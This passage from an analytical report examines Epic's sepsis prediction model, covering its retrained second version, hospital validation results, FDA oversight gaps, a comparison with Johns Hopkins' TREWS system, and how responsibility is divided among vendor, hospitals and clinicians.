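Epic left a fault in the product and told hospitals that tuning was their job. Hospitals that didn't tune the model passed the fault on to clinicians, who had to sort true alerts from false ones. At each step, people had less power to correct the problem. Epic could change the definition of sepsis and a hospital could change the score that triggers an alert, but a nurse could only decide whether to check the next patient. The medical board, the only forum outside companies and hospitals that routinely judges such work, had authority over clinicians, who had the least control.

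### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. The new model uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and signs of organ failure. In *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, Epic said that Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed its first model. But the definition appeared in 2016, two years before Epic released that model.

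Documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* show that Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before clinical use. Epic had earlier cited this duty in response to its critics, and now included it in its instructions.

Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four health systems, each of which had first trained the model on its own patients. The table shows the results when the alert score was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

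| Health system | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Alert score needed | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

On the same patients, the old model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and 7% to 14% of its alerts were correct. The new model is clearly better, and it still performed well when the researchers compared its timing with the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. But at every hospital, at least 74% of its alerts were false. MetroHealth had the highest AUC but a lower share of correct alerts than Oregon, because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. A hospital that copied another's alert threshold could also set it far too high or too low, since the score needed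 ranged from 14 to 37.

The new model cannot make reliable predictions in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, 30% of patients with sepsis met the criteria before a blood count was available, so the researchers had to exclude them from the results. A hospital that read only the AUC would not know that the model did not help these patients.

Mass General Brigham, a large Boston health system, tested the new version before deciding whether to use it. For almost six months in 2024, the model produced scores that clinicians could not see. Dutta and colleagues then compared the scores with three definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for the definition behind hospital quality reports and 0.85 for the one that public health officials use to track cases. At a balanced alert threshold, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, but only 11% of alerts were correct.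 The silent test, which many hospitals lacked in 2018, let the health system estimate the number of false alerts before nurses had to respond to any.

### Would today's rules catch the problem?

Product-level governance might have caught the flaw. The FDA's January 2026 guidance still treats alarms for immediate, life-threatening conditions as devices that need review, and a reviewer could have found the flaw by asking whether the predictions came before or after treatment. The federal disclosure rule for tools in health-record software, which HHS wants to cut back, could also have helped hospitals see how Epic had chosen its training data.

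But guidance is not binding, and the first version is still in use even though the second is better. Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. Local testing also remains voluntary for most American hospitals, so the gap at the process level has barely narrowed.

FDA clearance would not show that a sepsis alert saves lives. Only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised had links to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated just three on outcomes such as death or readmission (Shroff, 2026, *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*). No evaluation of the second version of Epic's alert has measured whether it prevents deaths.

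### A system with better evidence

In 2022, Adams, Henry and colleagues published prospective results for the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert system developed at Johns Hopkins University. It had monitored 590,736 patients in ordinary care at five hospitals. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before anyone gave them antibiotics. Patients whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a risk of dying in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower than the rest, after adjustment for how ill the patients were.

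The researchers did not randomise patients. Clinicians may have confirmed alerts fastest for patients whose sepsis was easiest to recognise and treat, so TREWS may not have caused all of the difference. Suchi Saria, who led the work, also founded Bayesian Health, which sells the system.

The developers and hospitals nevertheless produced evidence that Epic's early customers lacked. TREWS asked clinicians to evaluate each alert and record whether they agreed, and the team studied those responses. Clinicians evaluated 89% of alerts and confirmed 38% of the ones they evaluated. If the evaluation rate had fallen sharply, the hospitals would have known that staff were ignoring the system. An investigator could also find out what a clinician had concluded about a particular alert, so a hospital committee could question her about that judgment as well as the outcome.

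Bayesian Health then submitted a device based on TREWS to the FDA in March 2025. The FDA (2026) cleared it 14 months later, in a device category specific to sepsis software. Under the clearance, clinicians must not use the device as the sole basis for assessing a patient. In September, Bayesian Health (2026) announced that Medicare would pay hospitals extra for using it. Epic's incentives had also rewarded use, but here a regulator had examined the product before the payments began.

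### What the levels reveal and what they hide

Epic's model had a fault at each level, and each fault needed a different repair. Epic corrected much of the first by changing its definition of sepsis. Hospitals can address the second by training and testing the model on their own patients. Neither repair removes the false alerts, so Wong and colleagues recommend bedside screening by nurses, team discussions and a pause of several hours between repeated alerts for the same patient. A hospital that bought the new model without adopting these measures would still leave its clinicians with the third fault.

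Problems in this case also flowed from decisions back to the product, because Epic built the product from data on doctors' decisions to treat sepsis. The levels suggest a flow only from product to process to decision. The new version still depends partly on doctors' decisions, because Sepsis-3, as hospitals compute it from their records, counts a patient as having sepsis only if somebody ordered antibiotics and a culture. A patient whose sepsis nobody suspected is counted as not having it, both in the training data and in the model's evaluations. Alerts may also prompt doctors to order more antibiotics and cultures, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

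The alert score involves all three levels. Epic recommended a range as part of the product, and a hospital committee chose a number within the process level. That number then affected decisions by determining which patients a nurse was alerted about. After the 2021 study, Epic could blame the hospital's choice of number, and the hospital could blame the range Epic had recommended.

The three levels also leave out the commercial relationship between the hospital and the vendor. A hospital that relies on Epic for all its patient records can switch off the sepsis model, but it cannot easily change supplier over one bad algorithm. This weakens the threat of leaving, which is a customer's main sanction when no regulator has reviewed the product.
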